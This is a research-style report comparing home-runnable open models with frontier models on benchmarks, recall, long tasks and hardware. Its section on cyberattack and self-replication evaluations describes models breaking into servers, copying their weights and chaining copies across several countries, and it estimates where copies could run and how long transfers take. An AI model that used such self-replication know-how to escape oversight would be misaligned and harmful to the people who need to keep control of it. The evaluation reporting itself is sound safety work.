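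Artificial Analysis designed its Progress Index to stay consistent over time, so people can compare models released years apart. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory. That makes it the best scale for a current estimate, although Artificial Analysis has rated models on it under a single label for only a short time.

On this index, the best home-runnable models scored 300 in early December, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the frontier. By Raschka's count, closed models first reached Kimi's score on 1 September 2026, 93 days before he measured. They first reached Ergo's score on 9 June, 177 days before he measured and at about the time Claude Fable 5 came out.

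The second date gives a minimum lag for home-runnable models. Ergo was the best American open model, so it must have scored at least as high as Inkling 2 Mini, which comes from the American company Thinking Machines and is one of the two home-runnable models with 300 points. A closed model that reached Ergo's score had therefore also reached 300. The best home-runnable models were thus at least 177 days, or almost six months, behind on 3 December.

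The maximum lag is less certain. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of small models, Qwen3.8 27B comes fourth, just below a model with 299 points. On the old Intelligence Index, no closed model matched Qwen3.8 27B before GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026. If both indexes rank models in roughly the same order, the frontier passed 300 points after that date, so the lag is at most 273 days, or nine months.

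The frontier's recent pace gives a figure between the two limits. It rose from 337 to 368, or 31 points, in the 93 days before Raschka's count, which is one point every three days. At the same pace, it would have needed 111 days to climb from 300 to 337:

93 + 37 × 3 = 204 days, or 6.7 months

This assumes that the frontier moved as fast in the spring as in the autumn, and that the closed model of 1 September scored exactly 337. If the model scored higher, the pace since then was slower than one point every three days, and the lag is longer.

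For the phone-sized K2 Horizon 3.7B, which scored 242 in November, the same calculation gives 93 + 95 × 3 = 378 days, or just over a year. But a steady pace is a much weaker assumption over such a long period, and the ECI points to a longer lag. K2 Horizon 3.7B scored 18 points lower than Qwen3.6 35B A3B on the Progress Index, so it is probably no better than that model's predecessor, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The frontier had passed that older model's level by April 2025, almost 20 months before December 2026.

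| Size class | Best model and Progress Index score | Estimated lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large open models | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | 3 months |
| 4 to 40 billion parameters | Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, 300 | 6 to 9 months |
| Phone-sized, up to 4 billion | K2 Horizon 3.7B, 242 | 12 to 20 months |

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, scored 264, so its lag should lie between those of the gaming card and the phone.

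The estimate for home-runnable models could be too low. The ECI data from February implied a ten-month lag for a home-sized model, and a lag that long in December would not be surprising. Using a good 4-bit file adds a few weeks to the lag, since Artificial Analysis mostly tests models as companies host them, with less compression. A 10-point error in a model's score would change its lag by about a month at the frontier's recent pace, and by more if the frontier was improving more slowly when it passed that score.

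The lag for home-runnable models has thus been two to three times as long as the lag for the best large open models, as it was in 2025. In general ability, the best model that ran on a gaming card in December 2026 was comparable to closed models released between March and June that year, although models with equal total scores can have very different strengths. The best phone-sized model was comparable to the closed models of 2025.

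## Where small models fall further behind than their scores suggest

In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's then eight-month-old GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the small model led by 55 to 46 on the Agentic Index, which covers multi-step work with tools. But it scored −42 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-5 scored −10. Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5's overall score at the low setting and beat it on command-line tasks, 36% to 27%, but scored −45 on the knowledge test, where GPT-5 again scored −10.

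A model that runs on consumer hardware can therefore match a frontier model at one kind of work and be more than a year behind it at another.

### Facts

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 professional topics, including law, medicine and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that models must answer from memory, without web search, and that the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong, while "I'm not certain" counts as declining to answer. The score is:

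score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A score of −42 means the model got 42 more questions wrong than right out of every 100, for example 20 right and 62 wrong. Declined questions add and subtract nothing, so a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, raised the score to −10. It still answers only 17.3% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis's page on the model. When it doesn't get the right answer, it gives a wrong one 29% of the time and mostly declines otherwise. That is about 17 right and 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. Qwen3.5 27B must have gotten at least 42 wrong to score −42, so much of the improvement came from declining more often, which makes the model more trustworthy but doesn't add any facts.

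Large models recall far more facts. Artificial Analysis reported that Kimi K3 answered 46% correctly at its launch in July, and The Decoder gives about 31% for Qwen3.8 Max, the large model in the same family as Qwen3.8 27B. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues measured 39% for both GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which came out that July. In December 2026, Qwen3.8 27B recalled less than half as much as Grok 4, a closed model that was almost 17 months old. The test has changed slightly since 2025, but not enough to explain the gap. The lag is well over a year on factual recall, compared with six to nine months on general ability.

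This weakness barely affects the overall index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the June version, so the 29-point difference between Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B would have added only about two points to the gap between their overall scores.

### Looking the facts up

Small models store fewer facts, but a model with web search doesn't need to store them all. releasealert.dev's *LearningCircuit/local-deep-research* describes a free program that lets a local model use more than ten search engines and the user's own documents. The project reports that Qwen3.6 27B, running on an RTX 3090, scores about 95% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

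The developers reported this figure themselves, and SimpleQA suits a search program unusually well. Each question has one short, undisputed answer, which OpenAI's question writers had to support with a web page. Once a model can search, the test mostly measures whether it can find that page and copy the answer. The questions and answers are also public, so a search might turn up the answer key. Still, a 27B model could not get near 95% from memory alone, so search clearly makes up for a lot of missing knowledge on simple questions.

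Search helps less when a model can't write a good query. Jackson and colleagues point out that this requires understanding the context of the question, including its acronyms. The model also has to recognize when it lacks the answer, and Qwen3.8 27B does this better than Kimi K3. When Qwen lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 29% of the time, compared with 51% for Kimi K3. A small model that searches when it lacks the answer may be more reliable than a large one that guesses.

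Search needs an internet connection, and search engines run in data centers. Without search, a home user would have to rely on files saved in advance. A copy of Wikipedia would cover many everyday questions, but probably not most of those in AA-Omniscience, which come from sources such as statutes and technical documentation.

### Long tasks and hard science

The next table compares Qwen3.8 27B with Kimi K3, which came out a month earlier and has a hundred times as many parameters. The scores come from the Qwen page and from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. Kimi ran at its highest reasoning setting on every test except AA-Omniscience, where the only listed score is for the low setting.

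The fourth column shows Kimi's odds of success divided by Qwen's, where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. In the item response formula, this ratio doesn't depend on the test's difficulty, so we can use it to roughly compare the gap between the models on easy and hard tests.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Kimi K3 | Ratio of odds | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 48.0% | 46.0% | 0.9 | No |
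| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 79.8% | 85.0% | 1.4 | No |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 16.4% | 22.0% | 1.4 | No |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.5% | 93.5% | 1.5 | No |
| AutomationBench (office software) | 48.2% | 58.3% | 1.5 | Yes |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 82.0% | 88.7% | 1.7 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 33.9% | 46.9% | 1.7 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (harder command-line tasks) | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.4 | No |
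| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 17.3% | 42.4% | 3.5 | Yes |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 5.4% | 23.4% | 5.4 | Yes |

On most of these tests, Kimi's odds of success are 1.4 to 1.7 times Qwen's, whether the test is easy or hard. Qwen falls much further behind on facts and physics. On the hard part of CritPt's second version, Qwen scored 4.0% and Kimi 40.5%. The gap in odds was similar on the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, where Qwen scored 0.5% and Kimi 8.1%. Qwen was already using its highest reasoning setting, so more thinking of the same kind is unlikely to close these gaps.

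An easier test can make a model look more capable than it is. Qwen3.8 27B scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 5.6% on the harder version 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as software, security and machine learning. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, and Qwen succeeded in 11 of the 198 attempts, compared with 25 for Kimi K3 and 117 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Much of that gap is between open and closed models, whatever their size. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only two points ahead of Kimi K3 on the overall index, yet it scored 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, three times Kimi's score. Even if a home user could run Kimi, it would still fail most of these tasks.

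Ellis cites scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real bugs from open-source projects. The small model, Qwen3.6 27B, fixed 77.2% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 88.6%. Qwen therefore left twice as many unfixed, 22.8% compared with 11.4%, although people online have described it as only 12% behind. Ellis adds that the bugs all come from Python projects, while Ellis's company writes distributed systems in Go, where many parts of a program run at once.

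Long office tasks provide the best evidence for small models. On the business projects in AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 took an average of 83 turns and 56 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It was rated 1,496, and Qwen3.8 27B was rated 1,391. By the usual Elo formula, that 105-point gap means Qwen's work would win about 35% of direct comparisons.

Qwen did even better against closed models with similar totals. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, and those for GPT-5.6 Luna come from its *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)*.

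| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, autumn 2026 | 34 | 32 | 38 |
| AA-Briefcase rating | 1,398 | 1,178 | 1,339 |
| AutomationBench | 48% | 32% | 50% |
| AA-LCR | 82% | 77% | 84% |
| CritPt | 5% | 15% | 21% |
| AA-Omniscience score | −10 | −4 | −10 |

Qwen had the highest rating of the three on the longest office tasks and by far the lowest score in physics. Small models do badly on long tasks that also require expert knowledge or difficult reasoning, but much better on long tasks made up of manageable steps.

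These scores also take a long time to reach on consumer hardware. Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 67,000 tokens per index task, which would take 14 minutes on an RTX 5090 at 81 tokens per second and almost an hour on the fastest of the small desktops that StorageReview tested. Reading files would add to those times. With reasoning off, the model needs far fewer tokens, but its score on the November index drops from 20 to 10.

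### Repeated tries and recovery from mistakes

An average score doesn't show whether a model succeeds at the same tasks every time. Qwen3.8 27B's 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could mean that it always solves about 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. It could also mean that it has an 80% chance on each task every time, in which case it would solve a given task three times in a row only 51% of the time:

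0.798 × 0.798 × 0.798 = 0.51

The same calculation gives 61% for Kimi K3, so a five-point gap on single tries could be a ten-point gap for someone who needs the same job to succeed all three times. We can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth.

Partial credit can also make a model look more dependable than it is. On AutomationBench, a model earns points for each objective it completes. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% but completed every objective in only 41.6% of jobs, according to Artificial Analysis. Qwen3.8 27B scored 48.2%, so it completed every objective in at most 48.2% of jobs, and in well under that share if it follows the same pattern.

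Vending-Bench 2 gives some idea of how small errors accumulate over time. The model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to order stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, and a bad decision early on leaves less money for later. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a final balance of $463 for this home-sized model, less than it started with. The best result on the same page is $16,843. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports $1,198 for Kimi K2.5 and $4,432 for GLM-5, both large open models from about the same time.

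That gap is much wider than the one general benchmarks showed between these models. But results on this simulation vary a lot from run to run, and gains can compound, so a modest difference in skill may produce a large difference in profit. Qwen 3.5 Flash is also two generations older than Qwen3.8 27B, which is much better at office tasks.

The test doesn't distinguish models that make fewer mistakes from models that recover from them better. The customer-service experiments by Jang and colleagues are more informative about recovery, because the compressed Gemma 4 31B made up for most of its extra failed calls when it could try again. A home user can often give a model more attempts, but can't always undo a first attempt that sent emails or deleted files.

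### Long documents

Small models fall behind less on long documents than on facts. On AA-LCR, which tests whether a model can combine information from long texts, Qwen3.8 27B scored 82.0%, between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. It also scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on a medical test of the same kind, 22.8% to 21.7%.

Tests that require a complete answer are harder for every model. GDP.pdf gives credit only if a model meets every criterion, and its tasks have about 13 criteria each, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of tasks, Kimi K3 22.0% and Qwen3.8 27B 16.4%. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, these scores would mean that the models met 92%, 89% and 87% of individual criteria. Qwen may be almost as good as Astra on each criterion, but a lawyer who needs all 13 points right would get a usable answer from it about half as often.

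Models that run at home also used to accept less text than those that need data centers. Qwen3.8 27B accepts about 384 A4 pages at once, while Kimi K3 accepts about 1,573. But the newer Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini both accept close to a million tokens, about as many as Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis. At home, memory for the key-value cache and prompt processing time are more likely to limit the length of text, and compressing the weights can further reduce performance on long texts.

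### Public and private tests

To tune a model to a public test, developers build many practice tasks like the ones in it and train the model on them with reinforcement learning until it does well. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this is easy with public benchmarks. The model learns something, but it may improve much more on the test than on the work the test was meant to represent. Tuning to a private test is harder because developers can't see the tasks.

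The forum post that compared 17 benchmarks tried to measure the effect for open models in general. It divided the benchmarks into nine public and eight private ones and marked score levels on each, usually five percentage points apart. For each level, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several levels that no open model reached until DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Smoothing about 110 such measurements gave the lags of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

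The difference may have causes besides training for the test. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models may lag further on private tests because they are worse at reasoning. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to Chinese companies and use other hosts, some of which run the models badly. Several private tests also weren't fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which could have helped a closed model reach a given level earlier and made the lag look longer. The authors also let Claude Opus 4.7 make most of the decisions about which measurements to discard when nobody had tested an important model.

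The post doesn't separate small models from large ones, but the table of Qwen and Kimi scores suggests that small models' results drop at most slightly more on private tests. The private AutomationBench has the same odds ratio as most of the public tests. The other two private tests have much larger ratios, but they measure factual recall and research-level physics, where a small model would probably do badly even if the questions were public.

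The second comparison uses two versions of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis classified 18% of the index as private tests in June and 45% in September. On version 4.1.1, Kimi K3 scored 60, up from 57 at launch, according to Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52. On version 4.3.2, Kimi scored 44 and Qwen 34, according to Artificial Analysis's *Qwen3.8 27B vs Kimi K3*. The gap grew from 8 points to 10, even though the private share had more than doubled. Artificial Analysis's *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* shows that Qwen also went from a tie with the closed GPT-5.6 Luna to three points behind.

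If Qwen's August score had depended mainly on training for public tests, Qwen should have fallen much further behind Kimi than it did. The tests also became harder, so even the small changes may have nothing to do with the tests being private. But this comparison can't detect tuning that both open models share. For home-runnable models, it seems reasonable to add a few months to the lag for private tests, as for other open models, but the evidence doesn't support adding more.

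### What people who use them report

Users' reports are weaker evidence than tests, because people choose different tasks and rarely compare models side by side, but they cover work that benchmarks leave out. Ellis, for example, still uses Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for most programming work. Ellis runs the model on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with far more memory than a gaming card, so cheap hardware doesn't fully explain the complaints about reliability.

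Large open models can also be less useful in daily work than their scores suggest. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic has built around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code. Home users also have to find or build such software.

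Others have moved work from the cloud to their own machines. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista reports having mostly used DeepSeek V4 Flash through a cloud service because earlier models that ran on consumer hardware weren't productive enough. Qwen3.6 27B and 35B A3B were, on PCs with a 16 GB graphics card and 32 to 64 GB of ordinary memory. Sagrista explains a research problem to the model and proposes a couple of solutions, a use the article calls "quite modest". A person who already has possible solutions in mind can catch many of the model's errors.

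A developer who commented on the forum post had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, and sometimes chose the small model. It handled much of the boring work but needed close supervision, which forced the developer to keep understanding the code.

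## Cyberattack and self-replication tests by model size

In an emergency, a few dangerous abilities would matter more than average scores on office work or science questions. Two that evaluators test directly are breaking into computers and self-replication, in which a model copies its weights to another machine and starts running there. Switching off one computer would not be enough to stop a model that could do both.

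### How far large open models trail in hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares closed models with two large open ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, while eight call for a specialist with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

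AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One imitates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

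Small errors add up over a long attack, which could explain the longer lag. But AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, got a similar result with other tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in June, a lag of about four months. By CAISI's measure, the lag in general ability was longer, about six months, because GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

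In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag for the newer GLM-5.3, using a version of its capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

| Evaluator | Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
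|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

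All three organizations put the best large open model four to seven months behind. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar lag of 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI's figure is longer partly because it counts up to the day of measurement, while AISI counts up to the open model's release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says GLM-5.3 had been released by 29 September, so AISI's method would shorten Epoch AI's estimate by at least two weeks.

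A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because frontier models improved sharply in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for this comparison, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker.

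Kimi K3, an even larger model, partly closed the gap in July. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated company network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

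By autumn, large open models could carry out some cyberattacks from start to finish. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

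### The same skills in smaller models

These lags are all for models too large to run at home. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). At 4.5 bits per parameter, it needs 424 GB of memory, which would take fourteen RTX 5090 gaming cards. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are more than twice as large. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on server chips in the cloud.

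Hacking skill depends on training as well as size. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. A program can often check whether an attack worked, so the same kind of training should help small models too, as it has with programming. But a long attack on an unfamiliar network resembles the hard command-line tasks that Qwen3.8 27B almost always fails.

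The most useful test of small models comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow instructions to break into a server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the copy. The share of runs in which a model gained full control of the server measures hacking skill, and the share that ended with a working copy measures success at the whole task.

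| Model | Runs, excluding refusals | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |

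Qwen3.6 27B, which came out in April 2026, lagged closed models much less at self-replication than at hacking. It produced working copies 33% of the time, more often than Opus 4.5 and as often as GPT-5.4. The first closed model in the test to do at least as well was Opus 4.6, which is only two months older. But Opus 4, which is almost a year older than Qwen, broke in every time, so the small model was at least 11 months behind at hacking.

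The longer lag probably better reflects the gap in hacking skill, because the copying stage was easier for the small models. Closed models can't copy their own weights, so they had to copy those of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 119 GB file. Qwen3.6 27B copied its own weights, which take up less than half as much space. It also handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh context, while each closed model had to do everything in one session. Opus 4 found the weights in 35 runs but transferred them in only eight.

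Even the 11-month figure is tentative, because the server had a simple flaw, the models used different agent software, and the samples were small. Qwen succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate of producing copies could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. Air and colleagues also cite work by the security company AISLE, which found that small open models with well-designed software around them can match frontier models on some offensive tasks. The evidence is too limited to say how much further behind small models are than GLM-5.3 in hacking overall.

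### From separate skills to working copies

Earlier replication tests left out important parts of the job. In one of the Fudan University studies, from 2025, Qwen2.5 32B copied itself in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. The researchers had given it direct access to the destination machine, so it didn't have to break in. The result did show that a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card could copy itself.

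RepliBench, also from 2025, split replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model of unknown size, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it could try each task ten times. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries. RepliBench also scored each skill separately, so a high score didn't mean that a model could perform all of them in sequence.

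Palisade's 2026 test combined hacking with self-replication and checked whether a copy could continue the process. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

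This shows that a home-sized model can spread through several machines, but not that it would do so reliably. If each step had the same 33% chance of success as the first test, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The researchers measured later steps separately for the 122-billion-parameter model, and its success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

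Real networks would be harder to attack than the test servers. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each server had a single, easily exploited flaw and lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that companies use. The servers also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which is rare on real websites. The prompt told the model which machine to attack, and every machine already had a suitable chip. Outside the test, an agent would have to find such machines itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

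The test also measured only whether models could replicate when told to. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But a person could still tell a model to replicate. Some Qwen models often refused, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether models could replicate by writing a program rather than by copying their weights. The program had to train a tiny new language model, which then had to reproduce the program so that the cycle could continue. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). Hintze also ran eighteen compressed models locally, and none succeeded.

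Both open models that succeeded fit on a gaming graphics card when compressed to 4 bits, so Hintze goes too far in concluding that models small enough to run locally can't yet write what they would need to replicate themselves. Many of the eighteen local models were much smaller or older, and the larger ones were tested in only one conversation each, so the result doesn't show that compression caused the failures. The offspring could only repeat the program, so they posed no threat themselves.

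### Where a copy can run

A model that breaks into a computer can't run there unless the machine has enough memory for its weights. Most servers on the internet have no suitable graphics chip, as Air and colleagues point out, which leaves a model with far fewer places to copy itself than ordinary malware has. The larger the model, the fewer machines can hold it and the longer the transfer takes:

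transfer time in seconds = gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ connection speed in megabits per second

The table assumes 4.5 bits per parameter and a connection of 100 megabits per second. It counts only the weights, not the key-value cache.

| Model | Weights | Transfer time | Example of a machine that could hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | 20 minutes | PC with a 24 GB gaming card |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | 69 GB | 1.5 hours | Desktop with 128 GB of shared memory |
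| GLM-5.2 | 424 GB | 9.4 hours | Server with five 96 GB workstation cards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,575 GB | 35 hours | Servers with seventeen such cards between them |

Palisade ran Qwen3.6 27B on an A100, a server card with 80 GB of memory, so it did not test the gaming card setup in the first row of this table. In the customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, the same model made hardly any more faulty tool calls at 4 bits than at 16, so a compressed copy would probably work on a gaming card. It would have less room for the long records that agents build up, and Air and colleagues found that running out of context was already a common cause of failure.

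Qwen3.6 35B A3B has so few active parameters that it may not need a graphics card. An ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory and 60 GB per second of memory bandwidth could produce up to 35 tokens per second without one, though it would be slow to read long files.

In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face on its own initiative instead of copying them from the machine that launched the attack. A model could also stay on one machine and control others remotely, including those with too little memory to run it. Defenders could then stop the attack by finding and disconnecting that one machine, whereas they would have to find every independent copy if the model had replicated.

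Hintze expects that current large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change that. A 15 GB file on a gaming PC would attract much less attention. The open models that are best at breaking into computers can therefore run on fewer of them. GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, but it would have to find servers with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. Qwen3.6 27B could use a gaming PC, but it failed to take over even Palisade's undefended server in 42% of runs.

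## Running the largest open models outside a data center

Thunder Compute, which rents out accelerators, tells customers that Kimi K3 requires "multi-node GPU clusters", meaning several linked servers. But hobbyists have run the model on a laptop, on a home-built server and on four linked desktops. The laptop takes about three seconds per token, while the linked desktops generate almost 15 tokens per second.

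Their results should roughly apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in the autumn. The developers of Colibrì, a free program that runs both models, describe K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a different attention method for texts longer than 2,048 tokens. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters and are 1.56 TB to download.

### The speed ceiling for Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. At 4 bits per parameter, this means:

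memory for the weights = 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 TB

data read per token = 104 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 52 GB

As with other models, the actual files are a little larger. Dividing a machine's read speed by 52 GB gives its speed ceiling.

| Where the weights are | Read speed | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured with Kimi K3 | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive of a 64 GB laptop | 12.8 GB/s | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.34 | A few thousand dollars |
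| Ordinary memory of a server | 300 GB/s | 5.8 | About 4, with two RTX 5090s | Over €10,000 for the two cards alone |
| Four linked Mac Studios | 3,276 GB/s | 63 | 14.7 | $64,000 |
| One server with eight MI355X accelerators | 64,000 GB/s | 1,230 | 50 per user, with many users | Several hundred thousand dollars |

The 300 GB per second figure is for an older server with two processors, since an ordinary PC can't hold anywhere near 1.4 TB of memory. Willison gives 819 GB per second for a Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip, and the table's figure is based on four of them working in parallel without any delay. The first three measured speeds come from versions compressed to between 2 and 3 bits, which need less data per token. The laptop also exceeded its ceiling because most of the data it needed was already in memory.

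### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

Every token uses the same attention layers and shared experts. In Kimi K3, these parts account for more than half of the 52 GB. A program such as llama.cpp can put them on a graphics card and leave the other experts in the computer's ordinary memory. After the router chooses the experts for a token, the main processor does their arithmetic and sends the card only the result, a few thousand numbers. Copying the experts to the card would take longer, because the connection to the card is slower than the memory.

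The chosen experts take up 22.6 GB at 4 bits, which leaves 29.4 GB for the card. With the RTX 5090's bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, the reading time is:

29.4 ÷ 1,792 + 22.6 ÷ 300 = 0.092 seconds per token

The card thus raises the maximum speed from 5.8 to about 11 tokens per second. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a user who ran a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090s. The machine read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second, so an agent that opened 60,000 tokens of files would take 14 to 20 minutes to start writing.

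### Streaming experts from a disk

If the experts don't fit in memory either, a program can leave them on a solid-state drive and read only the ones that the router chooses. It keeps recently used experts in whatever memory is free, in case another token needs them. It can also predict which experts the next layer will need and start reading them early. The developers of Colibrì found that GLM-5.2's expert choices were 71.6% predictable one layer ahead.

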